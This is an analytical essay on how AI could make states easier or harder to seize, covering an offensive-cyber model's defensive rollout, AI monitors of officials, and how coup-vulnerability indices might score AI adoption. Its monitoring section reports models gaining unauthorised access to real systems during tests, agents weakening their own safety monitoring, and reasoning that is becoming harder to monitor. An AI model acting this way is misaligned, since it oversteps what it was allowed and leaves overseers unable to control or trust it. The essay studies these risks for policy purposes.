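On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It did not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model, for defensive use only, to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

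Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws within weeks, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In a separate search of open-source software, reviewers assessed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious and found that about 91 per cent were real. That is a far better rate than the coup monitor's, partly because software has many flaws and a reviewer can confirm one by reproducing it, whereas nobody can test a colonel's loyalty that way.

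Repairs were much slower, with maintainers having fixed only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws reported to them. Many reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted, but Anthropic acknowledged that its findings were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Better detection does little for a state's security if nobody has time to act on the results, whether they are reports of software flaws or alerts about officials.

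Outside experts disagreed about how large an advance Mythos Preview was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, combined about 15 sets of tests and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main practical advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered.

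In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up from its predecessors. But Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, the question that matters most for a state that protects its networks properly.

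Defenders had a head start of about five months, enough to repair many of the flaws they knew about but probably not to replace old government systems. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that by late September a Chinese company had released a model that anyone can download, with strong cyber abilities and no meaningful safeguards.

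IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a "differential access program" for a few major technology companies. None of the launch partners that got this head start was a legislature, court or public auditor. Safer software helps protect a state from outsiders who want to disrupt it, but it doesn't help overseers find out what a president is doing. A private company also chose who could prepare first, and a less careful company, or one under government pressure, might choose differently.

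### Smaller plots are harder to find

With a model as skilled as Mythos Preview, a few people may be able to disrupt a government's computer systems, which might once have required recruiting a team of specialists.

A smaller group is more likely to escape detection. The strict check in the table would miss every member of a group of 20 only about 1 per cent of the time, but every member of a group of five about 33 per cent of the time. AI could therefore improve monitoring and still leave the state worse at detecting plots, if it made the plots small enough.

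Even with such a model, a few hackers couldn't make soldiers and officials obey them, so it would mainly help plotters who already command troops. It would help them less in a country whose defenders had used their head start well.

### Whether AI can be trusted as the watcher

As governments give more work to AI agents, monitors will have to watch software as well as people. Monitors can read the reasoning that many models write out, but this advantage over monitoring people may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models may now do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

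An AI model processes words as long lists of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate these numbers into readable text, which might let an auditor notice a plan that the model had not written down. The company already uses such tools in some of its monitors. But Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of AI models on Anthropic's interpretability team, says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which covers monitoring more generally, warns that researchers poorly understand the limits of many techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

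An AI monitor might also misbehave. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company blamed its own security failures, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.

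None of these incidents involved a plot against a state, and Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. The incidents are still a reason not to let an AI monitor decide alone which alerts people see, because a model whose reasoning can lead it to an unauthorised action might also find reasons to dismiss a genuine warning.

Even a perfectly reliable monitor can be misused, because the officers best placed to stage a coup may work for the agency that runs it. They could exempt their own unit from monitoring or invent evidence against loyal rivals. A separate body could run a second monitor to catch this, preferably with a model from another company, since two copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. To guard against a takeover by a sitting president, that body has to be outside the president's control.

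A second monitor lets more people read officials' private messages, which creates another opportunity for abuse. The state could reduce this risk by showing the second monitor only the cases the first has flagged, but then the second would never learn whom the first had chosen not to flag.

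## How an index should represent AI

Two governments that buy the same monitoring software could face different risks, depending on who else can see what it flags. A vulnerability index has to quantify that difference. Coup forecasters have so far mostly avoided the problem by leaving AI out.

### What coup forecasters measure

*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, from the London School of Economics, describes two models that graduate students there built from data on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. One shows how much each factor adds to a country's estimated risk. The other finds the past cases most similar to a country today and counts how many were followed by a coup. For Burkina Faso in 2022, a coup followed in nine of the ten closest cases.

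The armed forces' influence over government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next one. Countries that had experienced a coup in the previous five years had a predicted risk about 10 percentage points higher. Growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own. None of the factors LSE discusses measures AI.

Other forecasters use similar data. *De mest risikable politiske regimer i 2025* describes a model from EIFO, Denmark's export credit agency, that uses a country's type of government, institutions, economy and history of instability. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026) combines data on armed conflict, development, democracy and news events. The closest thing to an AI variable is in Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*, which explains forecasts for 2020 that used the number of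 mobile phones per person and the share of people online.

Those forecasts came from a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts countries by a series of questions, such as whether they had a recent coup. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether phones raise or lower the risk. With data on enough past coups, a random forest could even find that phones raise the risk in some countries and lower it in others. But there are almost no past coups from which to estimate the effect of advanced AI.

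Copying the signs of coefficients from these models is also risky. LSE found that stronger judicial constraints on the executive were associated with a higher risk of a coup, and suggests that ruling groups often use the courts as a weapon where power is concentrated. The result may also be an artefact, because judicial constraints overlap with other factors in the model, such as electoral democracy, and this can give individual estimates odd signs. A score for incumbent takeovers that copied this sign would rate a state as safer when its president weakened the courts, which would be absurd.

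The LSE models missed the attacks on the US Capitol in January 2021 and on Brazil's government buildings in January 2023. LSE says structural data can't detect crises that grow out of political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. Adding an AI term to a coup model would not fix this limitation.

### A pilot index that includes AI

CORDA, a pilot index from 2026, scores 27 countries on their exposure to democratic decline that AI makes worse. A higher score means less exposure. Denmark was the least exposed, with 86.2, and China the most, with 28.6. The index combines 29 indicators about AI with 88 about the health of each country's democracy, grouped into five drivers of decline: economic inequality, a polluted information environment, splits within the elite, weak state capacity and polarization.

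Liberal democracies took the top ten places. According to The Korea Times, Denmark also leads the 2026 ranking from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that measures democracy largely through experts' ratings. Three-quarters of CORDA's indicators are about democracy, so the index may add little to an ordinary democracy ranking. A simple test would be to remove the 29 AI indicators and see how many countries change rank.

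The CORDA pilot leaves out many of the issues in the debate about seizure. Its state capacity driver covers the risk that AI develops faster than governments can regulate it, but not the risk from AI inside the executive branch. The builders acknowledge this gap and say that later versions should also consider surveillance and loyalty screening. The pilot covers only the harm that AI might do to a democracy, and the builders say that later versions should count its benefits too, such as better fact-checking.

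The builders included democracy indicators because they wanted a given level of AI capability to count more heavily against authoritarian states than against democracies. A plain average doesn't do this. If one AI indicator carries 1 per cent of the total weight, a ten-point fall in it lowers a country's total by 0.1 points, whether the country is Denmark or China. The democracy indicators lower China's total, but they would do so even if China used no AI. An indicator's effect does vary slightly between countries, but only because CORDA ignores any indicator for which a country has no data, which gives the remaining ones more weight.

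CORDA's ranking held up under most changes of method, but not when the builders replaced the plain average with a geometric mean. A geometric mean multiplies the five driver scores and takes the fifth root, so one weak driver lowers the overall score more than it would in a plain average. New Zealand, which scores relatively poorly on polarization, fell from 10th place to 19th.

A geometric mean would also move the index further from what its builders wanted. Suppose a democracy scores 80 on four drivers, an authoritarian state scores 30 on the same four, and both score 50 on the driver that contains the AI indicators. If that driver falls to 40 in both countries, a plain average lowers each country's overall score by 2 points. A geometric mean lowers the democracy's score by about 3.2 points and the authoritarian state's by only 1.5.

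*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reuses the pilot's CORDA scores, averaging them with measures of corruption, AI law and AI readiness as part of a composite ranking of countries. Readiness counts in a country's favour, which is reasonable for a ranking of national weight in AI governance. But anyone who used the composite in a vulnerability index would be assuming, without argument, that AI readiness makes a country less vulnerable.

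### What each formula can express

Let *A* be AI adoption and *I* institutional strength, each scaled from 0 to 1, and let *V* be the vulnerability score, which is higher for states that are easier to seize. Nobody has estimated the coefficients below, which are invented only to show what each kind of formula can and can't do.

The simplest formula adds AI as one more risk: *V* = *b*₀ + 0.3*A* − 0.4*I*, where *b*₀ is a starting value common to all countries. Going from no adoption to full adoption raises every country's score by 0.3. With a minus sign in front of 0.3*A*, it would lower every score by the same amount. By choosing the sign, the index's builder assumes either that AI adoption makes every state easier to seize or that it makes every state harder to seize.

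Multiplying non-negative terms lets the size of AI's effect vary between countries, but not its sign. If *V* = *A* × (1 − *I*), the slope on *A*, meaning the change in *V* for each unit of adoption, is 1 − *I*. That is 0.8 in a country with *I* = 0.2 and 0.1 in a country with *I* = 0.9, so AI counts far more against the weaker country, as CORDA's builders wanted. But 1 − *I* can never be negative, so this formula can't represent the view that AI protects countries with strong institutions.

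Adding an interaction term makes a reversal possible:

*V* = *b*₀ + 0.3*A* − 0.4*I* − 0.5*AI*

Here *AI* means *A* multiplied by *I*. The slope on *A* is now 0.3 − 0.5*I*, which is positive when *I* is below 0.6 and negative above it. Raising adoption (*A*) from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.12 to the score of a country with *I* = 0.2 and subtracts 0.09 from the score of a country with *I* = 0.9.

| Formula | Slope on AI adoption | View it expresses |
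|---|---|---|
| *b*₀ + 0.3*A* − 0.4*I* | +0.3 everywhere | Adoption makes seizure easier |
| *b*₀ − 0.3*A* − 0.4*I* | −0.3 everywhere | Adoption makes seizure harder |
| *A* × (1 − *I*) | Between 0 and 1 | Adoption makes seizure easier, mostly where institutions are weak |
| *b*₀ + 0.3*A* − 0.4*I* − 0.5*AI* | From +0.3 to −0.2 | Adoption amplifies existing institutions |
| One formula for coups and another for incumbent takeovers | Can differ between the two | The effect depends on who is trying to seize power |

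An interaction term allows a reversal but doesn't guarantee one. If its coefficient were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the slope would be +0.05 even in a country with perfect institutions, so adoption would make every state easier to seize. The amplification view therefore holds only if the interaction is large enough to reverse the slope's sign.

The formula also implies that institutions matter more as a state adopts more AI. The slope on *I* is −0.4 − 0.5*A*, so the same improvement in the courts reduces vulnerability 60 per cent more at *A* = 0.8 than at *A* = 0.2. If that were true, a country planning to automate its civil service would have more reason than other countries to fund its auditors.

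Measurement errors could reverse the advice for countries near the turning point. A country whose true institutional strength is 0.55 has a slope of +0.025, but if experts rate it at 0.65, the index will give it a slope of −0.025. The score hardly changes, but the government would conclude that more AI makes it safer when it actually makes it less safe. An index should not report the slope's sign for countries this close to the turning point.

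### When adoption weakens institutions

The interaction formula treats institutional strength as fixed while adoption rises. Suppose instead that each unit of adoption also lowers *I* by 0.3, for example because the executive no longer depends on officials who might refuse an order. Adoption then has a direct effect on *V*, and an indirect one through the damage to institutions:

(0.3 − 0.5*I*) + 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.5*A*)

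For a country with *I* = 0.9 and *A* = 0.5, the direct effect is −0.15 and the indirect effect is +0.195. The total is +0.045, so adoption now makes a well-governed country slightly easier to seize. At this level of adoption, the turning point moves from *I* = 0.6 to *I* = 0.99, which hardly any country would reach.

Any erosion rate above about 0.23 per unit, not just 0.3, reverses the sign for this country. Two researchers who agree that AI amplifies institutions could still disagree about whether Denmark should automate its ministries if they expect different rates of erosion.

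An index can account for erosion by remeasuring *I* every year, provided the measure covers practical limits on the executive as well as laws. One possible indicator is the number of people outside the president's control who would have to cooperate for the state to arrest a judge or close an electoral commission.

### Separate scores for coups and incumbent takeovers

A single score also hides cases where AI lowers one risk and raises another. Suppose AI monitoring cuts a country's yearly risk of a coup from 2 to 1 per cent but raises its yearly risk of an incumbent takeover from 1 to 3 per cent. If the two events are independent, the chance of at least one of them in a year rises from 2.98 per cent (1 − 0.98 × 0.99) to 3.97 per cent (1 − 0.99 × 0.97).

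The country's risk would fall by half in a coup forecast but rise by a third in a combined index. Both figures would be correct, but neither would show that the main danger now came from the president's office instead of the army. Someone who saw only the combined figure might recommend even more monitoring of the army.

The two risks are probably linked, but they are so small that assuming independence hardly affects the total. Adding them gives 3 and 4 per cent.

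Adding the two risks also treats a coup and an incumbent takeover as equally bad, although one may be bloodier and the other longer-lasting. Publishing the risks separately lets readers judge which is worse. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology, Version 10* (2026) is a good precedent. It covers 174 countries with 155 indicators and deliberately gives no single score for democracy.

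### Whose adoption the data count

The formula needs a measure of *A*, but most of the available measures count adoption by the wrong people. The best-known rankings measure readiness for AI. CADE's *Oxford's Government AI Readiness Index 2025 released* describes the ranking by the consultancy Oxford Insights as an assessment of how well governments are placed to adopt and govern AI. The ranking therefore combines *A* and *I* in one number, while an interaction formula needs a separate measure of each.

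Suppose a readiness score is the average of *A* and *I*. A country with *A* = 0.8 and *I* = 0.2 then gets the same score, 0.5, as a country with *A* = 0.2 and *I* = 0.8. But the interaction formula, leaving out *b*₀, gives the first country a vulnerability of +0.08 and the second −0.34. High scorers in the Oxford Insights ranking also tend to have good governance, so a statistician who used the ranking to measure adoption might wrongly credit AI with the safety that good governance produced.

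The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers a country's digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) gives the 2023 scores as 0.771 for the United States, 0.698 for France and 0.635 for China, and notes that the index measures preparedness for adoption. The scores do not reveal that China's police use far more AI surveillance than France's. The OECD's index (2026) combines national AI capabilities with progress on the organisation's AI recommendations, so a high score could reflect either.

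These rankings also disagree. Telecom Live's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* notes that India ranks 27th on the Oxford Insights index but in the top three on a Stanford index that gives credit for talent, research and start-ups. *Are We Ready for AI?*, a technical note from the Inter-American Development Bank, compared seven leading rankings and found average correlations of only 33 to 47 per cent. At 40 per cent, one ranking accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in another. The choice of ranking would therefore have a large effect on an index's results.

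Data on actual use of AI come closer to measuring adoption, but they mostly cover the general public and private companies. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), which compares countries over time, uses LinkedIn data on the share of workers with AI skills. That share could rise because banks hired more engineers, which has little to do with how easily someone could seize the state.

Some governments publish records of their own AI use. The US inventory lists each agency's AI systems, and Brazil's CGU has broken down the users of its purchasing software by branch of government. These records come closest to what an index needs because they show who has the tools. But an index based on them would score a government that lists all its uses higher than one that has just as many and publishes nothing.

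Steven Feldstein's surveillance index for the Carnegie Endowment covers an important group of AI users, police and security agencies. It records which countries have technologies such as facial recognition and smart policing, but doesn't distinguish lawful use from abuse. It doesn't cover AI in courts, audit offices or newsrooms. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), Feldstein argues that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and hold governments accountable. An index that used only the surveillance data would miss the ways AI helps activists.

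Secret systems are a problem for all these measures. Schwab and colleagues had a similar problem when searching for AI rules in 20 jurisdictions. They recorded a rule as absent only after a comprehensive search, and marked the case as uncertain if the search was limited. An adoption index could do the same for police AI, so that readers don't mistake a failure to find a system for evidence that none exists. CORDA does not penalise countries for missing data, which is fair when a poor country lacks statisticians but too generous when a government hides what its police have bought.

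### Measuring the limits on AI

Data on institutions are much better. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes a dataset that covers 202 countries and territories and more than 600 attributes of democracy, to which over 4,200 scholars and other experts contributed. Someone building an index could use it to measure how independent a country's courts are or how well its legislature supervises the executive.

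General ratings like these may not show whether anyone can restrain the state's AI. A country might have excellent courts whose judges have never seen the logs of a police system. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven jurisdictions had created a body to evaluate AI, but only the European Union's had the power to act on its findings. Nearly 70 per cent of the outright prohibitions in their sample included no way of detecting a breach. The study covers rules for general-purpose AI, not government surveillance in particular, but it shows why an index should not give full credit for a law or an agency just because it exists.

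Regime type is an even cruder stand-in. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that the features that enable authoritarianism "do not map neatly to regime type". These features include merged data, gaps in oversight, and administrative systems joined to military ones. An index that rated all democracies as having good safeguards would miss the democracies with these features. The features also don't require advanced or accurate AI, so an index that measured only how sophisticated a country's AI was would miss crude systems that nobody supervises.

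An index would be more useful if it recorded, for each important system, who can give it orders, whether anyone outside the executive can read its logs without permission, whether it holds all its data centrally or leaves them with separate bodies, and how much armed force one person can command through it. Collecting this information for 150 countries would take far more work than downloading a readiness score, and for many countries the answer would be "unknown".

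### Why past data cannot supply the coefficients

There is hardly any data yet from which to estimate coefficients for AI, as a forecaster normally would. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) studies coups in about 130 countries and roughly 11,000 country-years, but its data cover 1950 to 2021, before governments began using chatbots and AI agents. A variable for advanced AI would be zero in nearly every row of such a dataset.

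Coups are also rare. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* forecast about five attempts that year among 161 countries and described that figure as probably too high. Suppose half the world's countries adopt some AI system, each half would otherwise have 2.5 attempts a year, and the system halves the adopters' risk. Researchers would need about 68 attempts, which would take 18 years, for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing this large effect from luck. They would need roughly four times as many attempts to detect a similarly large difference in the effect between countries with strong and weak institutions. Data on incumbent takeovers would not help much, since Baturo and Tolstrup's count of them also averages about five a year.

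The calculation is optimistic because it assumes countries adopt AI at random. Governments may buy AI when they already face unrest, as Beraja and colleagues found for surveillance AI. Dangers that existed before the AI would then tend to appear in a model as effects of it. Controlling for those dangers is difficult because researchers have proposed hundreds of causes of coups and there are few coups to test them on. If someone tested 200 irrelevant factors, about ten would look statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

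A broader outcome gives more events to study. *A Global Early-Warning System* counts 662 instances of political instability in 5,830 country-years, or about one in nine. But political instability covers much more than the seizure of a state, and a coefficient estimated to predict unrest might have the wrong sign for predicting an incumbent takeover. A president who uses AI to suppress every protest could make a country look more stable while taking control of it.

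Measures of AI are also too new. *The Chancellor Trap* uses the Oxford Insights ranking only in supplementary tests, because it covers fewer years than the other data and shrinks the sample. Even a long record would mostly describe older kinds of AI, so a coefficient estimated from the past decade could be out of date by the time it was applied.

### Leaving AI out

One option is to leave AI out for now, which seems right for a forecast of next year's coups. Military influence and recent coups already identify many of the countries at greatest risk. Adding AI would probably make the forecast worse, because it would be badly measured and it is unclear whether it raises or lowers the risk. Forecasters can also check their forecasts against what happens and add AI later if it improves them.

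Waiting to include AI is harder to justify for an index of exposure to incumbent takeovers over the next ten years. Leaving AI out sets its coefficient to zero, which is also a guess, and one that few people in this debate would defend. The index would also give the same score to two countries with equally good laws and courts, even if one had put its whole army under a single automated command.

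### Publishing scores under rival signs

Another option is to calculate the index once for each view and publish all the results. The table shows these results for three invented countries with *b*₀ = 0.7, using the additive and interaction formulas from above. A higher score again means a more vulnerable state.

| Country | AI left out | Adoption makes seizure easier | Adoption makes seizure harder | Adoption amplifies institutions |
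|---|---|---|---|---|
| High adoption, strong institutions (*A* = 0.8, *I* = 0.9) | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| High adoption, weak institutions (*A* = 0.8, *I* = 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Low adoption, middling institutions (*A* = 0.2, *I* = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The country with high adoption and weak institutions is more vulnerable than the one with high adoption and strong institutions on every view of AI's effect, so readers can rely on that comparison. Whether it is also more vulnerable than the country with low adoption depends on the view, because the order reverses if adoption makes seizure harder. Nobody knows which view is right, so the index would show that order as uncertain.

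The drawback of separate scores is that people like a single ranking. A government could quote whichever column made it look best, and journalists might average the columns, which would bring back the problem the separate scores were meant to solve. If most of the ranking changed from one column to the next, readers might also reasonably doubt that the index was useful. Showing each country's range of positions, from the best assumptions to the worst, would make selective quotation a little harder.

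### Splitting AI by user and purpose

The most informative option is to replace the single measure of AI adoption with separate measures for different uses, because people disagree much less about particular uses than about AI in general. Few would dispute that a robot army under one person's command makes an incumbent takeover easier, or that an audit office with AI and access to the government's spending records makes one harder, though some might think the second effect is small.

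Suppose that a score for vulnerability to incumbent takeovers gives AI adoption by the executive a coefficient of +0.4 and adoption by overseers a coefficient of −0.3. One country scores 0.8 for executive adoption and 0.2 for overseer adoption, and another scores 0.5 for both. Their average adoption is the same, but AI adds 0.26 to the first country's vulnerability score and only 0.05 to the second's. The index's builder could also multiply the overseers' term by *I*, since an auditor's software achieves nothing if the president can withhold the files.

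The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) awards countries points for things like government policy and the involvement of civic groups. It separately assesses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks and subtracts a penalty for them from the country's final score. A vulnerability index could treat a few dangerous arrangements, such as secret monitoring of judges, the same way. A penalty always counts in the same direction, but that is less of a problem for uses that hardly anyone thinks are safe.

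Splitting AI by user would also give governments better incentives. *Are We Ready for AI?* warns that countries may "invest for the index" instead of making real progress. If AI adoption as a whole lowered the vulnerability score, a government could improve its score by buying police cameras. If adoption raised the score, governments would have a reason to hide the AI they used. Giving credit for independent access to the logs would at least encourage governments to open them.

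Each new measure needs its own data sources, coefficients and guesses, and it would remain unclear whether some uses of AI raise or lower the risk. Military planning tools, for instance, might help officers plot a coup or help the government defend itself. Someone starting now could publish separate scores for coups and incumbent takeovers that leave out AI, and show beside them how each view of AI's effect would change them. The builder could first add the few uses whose effect is fairly clear, then others as the evidence improves. The builder should start collecting detailed data immediately, even for systems the index doesn't yet score, because details such as who could read a police system's logs in 2026 will be very hard to reconstruct in ten years.
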